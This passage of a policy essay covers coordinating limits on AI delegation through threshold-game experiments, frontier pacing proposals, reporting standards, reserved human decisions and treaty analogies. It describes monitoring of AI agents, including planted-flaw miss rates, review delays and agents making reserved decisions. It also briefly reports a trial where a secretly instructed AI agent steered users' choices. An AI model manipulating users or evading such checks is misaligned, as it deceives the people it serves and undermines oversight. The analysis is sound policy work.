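| Neither | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it, because no player had a reason to buy an extra chip alone. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, for a chip that cost €1. The ten players together gained €2 from it.

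The students who knew only the loss proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged about 158 per group, but bought only 77. In the version where students knew everything, two groups failed, each because one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Their theory predicts that cooperation survives while the range of possible thresholds is narrower than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, or 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips. The same calculation gives a limit of five numbers in the invented game.

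| Possible threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The results in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012. Barrett and Dannenberg probably reused the earlier sessions, so only the three middle rows would be new evidence.

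### Warnings that arrive halfway

Uncertainty about a real danger may shrink as people get closer to it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such a reduction in uncertainty would restore cooperation. They had 240 people play a version of Milinski's ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each and two chances to pledge. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of those learned before round six that the range had narrowed.

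| What players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 halfway | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 halfway | $124 | 70% |

Only the narrower warning made much difference, and the gap between 70% and 30% could be due to chance because each version had only ten groups. Two of the ten groups with the narrower warning raised the $132 needed to be completely safe.

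Hurlstone and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which groups did better without learning anything new about the threshold. Non-binding pledges helped because richer players could signal that they would make up for poorer ones. A compulsory interim target halfway through the game also helped a little. An interim target is useful only if players can see the running total, so this result gives some support for having a metric.

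In these repeated games, however, the computer showed everyone the exact contributions after each round, and cooperation still suffered when players didn't know the threshold. None of the experiments compared good measurements of the current total with bad ones, so the claim that better measurement would help people cooperate over AI rests on theory.

The players also knew that a dangerous threshold existed, while many people doubt that delegation to AI has one. Uncertainty about the loss did no damage in a game where the loss was at least €10, and so always worth avoiding. If players thought the loss might be zero, they would probably contribute less, as players did at the lower risks in Milinski's experiment.

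A metric could still help to locate a threshold. Researchers could track it over time for signs that institutions were becoming harder to run without AI, such as longer outages after a system failed. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold, so even a vague warning may help. But Barrett and Dannenberg caution that warning signals can be wrong or arrive too late to act on. With delegation, a late warning might come after the people who used to do the work had retired.

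### Proposals to slow AI development

The main attempts to coordinate in 2026 concern the companies that build the most capable AI models. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They didn't propose a limit or a way to measure one.

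A few days later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. Under this definition, regulators would have to measure what models can do, but would not need to know how many decisions people have handed over to them. However, the more research a company automates, the sooner its models are likely to exceed the specified level.

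In September, Anthropic's chief executive joined the call, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists Amodei's three steps as outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows what such access can provide and how much a company may redact.

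Amodei has since published a second part, which sets out five elements as a minimum for AI legislation and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, objects that Anthropic, while trying to set a good example, is racing towards superintelligence and so pushing other companies to race as well.

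The White House took a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies will police themselves. The auditor would need a seeded-flaw test to find out whether a company's human approval step works.

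Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries planned to hold their next exchange by November. An incident channel needs a shared definition of an incident but no index. A deal to slow down would need much more, because each side would have to check what the other was doing. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to check China's compliance with confidence does not exist yet. He considers a formal treaty unrealistic because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and he expects Trump and Xi to strike a deal only after an AI accident has killed people.

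Binding federal rules in the United States also look difficult, despite big Democratic gains in the November elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, sees better prospects for narrower measures such as mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress.

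### Reporting rules for AI companies

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish information about safety. California's governor signed its law in September 2025. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues point out that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose what they have handed over to AI agents. A California government agency has recommended compulsory reports of automation levels, but companies still choose their own figures.

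Pistillo and colleagues propose that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), quickly set up a task force to write a common standard. Companies would report to the government in confidence or in the documents that state laws already require, and independent assessors would check the reports. The standard would cover seven things:

| What a company would report | Why it matters |
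|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws that get past both monitoring software and people | Tests the whole system of review |
| Time from an agent's action to the flag, from flag to human review, and from review to a fix | Shows how long a misbehaving agent can keep working |
| Automation level of each type of research task | Reveals lines of research that AI runs from end to end |
| Computing power that agents can use for experiments without asking | Shows what agents could do with their freedom |
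| Decisions reserved for people | Sets a limit that others can check |
| Share of flawed AI proposals for those decisions that people reject | Tests whether the approval is real |
| Cases where an agent made a reserved decision anyway | Shows whether the limit holds |

Response time is easy to calculate from an ordinary incident log. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the three delays add up to 168 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a government could treat a sudden increase in response time as a warning that a company's reviewers are overwhelmed. Two bills in Congress would let federal officials issue emergency orders, and officials with that power would need such a warning.

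The miss rate needs a more precise definition. Suppose testers plant 1,000 flaws and the software flags 900 of them. People notice 20 of the other 100 unaided, but wrongly dismiss 300 of the 900 flags as false alarms. If a flaw counts as missed only when neither the software nor a person noticed it, the miss rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. If the dismissed flaws count too, it is 380 out of 1,000, or 38%. The second definition is closer to what a government wants to know, because a dismissed flaw still does damage.

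Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring software by planting failures. It could therefore gain business from a compulsory standard, and it also knows from experience that the tests are feasible. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the software flags.

### Minimum numbers of people

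Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments set minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle an outcome, for high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to track who belongs to these coalitions over time, and to test whether they could return decisions to people if they had to.

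On the five-member committee that decides by majority, the minimum becomes a limit on AI seats. If every coalition that can settle a matter must include at least one person, the committee can have at most two AI members, because three would form a majority. If every such coalition must include at least two people, the limit is one AI member. Anyone can check whether the committee meets the limit from its membership list, without an index or a denominator.

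A minimum set this way is a political choice, so nobody has to know where the dangerous threshold is. But a committee could meet the minimum while an AI system writes its shortlist, or while its members approve everything their software recommends. The rule would therefore have to cover who controls the options, and inspectors would have to check that people judge those options themselves.

### What each attempt would need to measure

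| Initiative | What the parties would have to measure | Closest figure at present |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the frontier | Capability of models, and automation of AI research | Epoch Capabilities Index; Anthropic's R&D Automation Index |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | None in public |
| US–China dialogue | Incidents, and large training runs if the two sides agree to limit them | Companies' voluntary incident reports |
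| State reporting laws | Whatever each law specifies, on common definitions | Companies' own safety reports |
| Apollo's proposed standard | Miss rates, response times, automation levels and computing power | Scattered company disclosures |
| RAND's minimum participation | Human membership of decisive coalitions | None |

None of these initiatives depends on a total for all the decisions people have handed to AI. Most need a few facts about a few companies. Only Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation would cover ministries and armies, and even they propose separate minimums for each field. The lack of a total is therefore not holding back attempts to slow AI development. It matters more for the gradual spread of delegation through banks, shops and public offices, where hardly anyone is trying to coordinate.

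### Treaties that count things

Climate policy is a test of whether a good metric is enough for governments to coordinate. In 1992 they agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and they have had excellent measurements ever since. Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2014 that greenhouse gas concentrations were still rising after more than two decades of diplomacy, and concentrations have kept rising since.

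The metric may still have been useful. Emissions might have been higher without it, and people can tell the policy is falling short only because stations record the concentration. But the record suggests that seeing a problem clearly gives governments little reason to stop contributing to it, which fits the experiments.

The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, did much better. It limits how much each country produces and consumes of certain chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Companies can weigh these chemicals, and customs officers can stop them. The treaty does contain a small index, which weights each chemical by the damage a tonne does to ozone. But the weights come from chemistry, and the limits apply to the tonnes factories make, not to the state of the ozone layer.

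Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the treaty's success largely to restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside. A country joins if it expects others to join and would lose more from the restrictions than it would gain by staying out.

The same approach works in the invented game when the threshold is anywhere from 1 to 20. A company that delegates gains 1 and expects to lose 0.25, for a net gain of 0.75. A fee of 0.80 for delegating would turn that into a loss of 0.05, so all ten companies would hold back and each would end with 0 instead of an expected −1.5. Collecting the fee requires knowing which companies delegate, but not what the threshold is. Whoever sets the fee still needs some idea of the harm, because a fee on harmless delegation would only waste its benefits.

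Barrett and Dannenberg also cite MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Early rules on oil limited how much a tanker could discharge at sea, where almost nobody was watching. Negotiators later required tankers to have equipment such as separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector in any port can see. Once many ports required the equipment, a ship without it could dock in few places. A similar rule for AI might require every agent that makes payments to use an identifiable token. Shops that accepted only such tokens would push everyone else towards using them.

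Nuclear arms control also relied on items that inspectors could count. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in front of each other's inspectors, without having to agree on how likely a nuclear war was. Even so, the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

Favaro and Clark of Anthropic use the INF Treaty as an example of verification that worked, but warn that verification will be harder for AI. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. The equipment used for training has many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Arms controllers took decades to build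 their inspection systems and the trust behind them, and Favaro and Clark don't think there is that much time for AI.

### Decisions reserved for people

Governments can also list the decisions that AI may not make. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without an index or an estimate of how much else their armed forces had automated. Medicare's trial of AI screening similarly requires people to make any decision to refuse coverage.

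Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to publish lists of the decisions they reserve for humans. Their candidates include approving an expensive training run, releasing a model, shutting down agents and weakening the monitoring of agents. It is currently unclear which decisions any company has promised to leave to humans. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which.

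A list of reserved decisions is easier to write and to check than an index, and a breach is a single event that an investigator can document. The list also directs attention to the decisions where a mistake would be hardest to undo. But it protects less than it appears to if the people making the reserved decisions rely on AI to prepare them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. They don't give the rate for people without such an agent, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the result is a good reason to plant flawed proposals among the genuine ones.

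Lists of decisions reserved for humans also do little to prevent harm from many small handovers. No legislator would reserve choices as minor as which kettle to buy or who works on Tuesday. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose influence mainly because institutions stop needing them, a society could obey every rule on its list and its people could still lose influence. The lists protect against a disastrous choice by a machine, but detecting the slower change would require figures on staffing, skills and the share of decisions made by AI.

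### When competition overrides the measure

The most pessimistic view is that better measurement won't matter, because competition will force everyone to delegate. Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that each week a company waits, a rival can release a better model and attract the company's customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

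The invented game can include this pressure. Suppose again that everyone knows the threshold is six and can see that five companies delegate. This time, a company that holds back loses 6 because its customers leave for those rivals. If it becomes the sixth to delegate, it triggers the loss and ends at 1 − 5 = −4, which is better than −6, so it delegates. The remaining four follow, and all ten end at −4 even though they had a perfect metric and knew the threshold.

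A measure can't remove this pressure, but it can make promises more credible. Favaro and Clark say they expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. No company can act on a promise like that unless it can see what its rivals are doing. It needs figures for each rival, such as the size of its training runs or the computing power it gives to agents, because one company could cheat without changing an industry average much. Penalizing a company for cheating requires the same information.

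Starting with rules in one country may be easier than starting with a treaty. Lifland and colleagues argue that rules for American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal. This seems plausible, but less so if Chinese developers stop depending on American work.

The pressure also varies between fields. An AI company can lose its lead in months, and a trading firm may lose money to faster rivals within a day. But courts and benefits offices have no competitors that will take their cases if they decide them more slowly. They do face pressure to save money, but their own government sets their budgets. A parliament could require these bodies to count automated decisions, keep trained staff and leave certain refusals to people, without waiting for other countries to agree.
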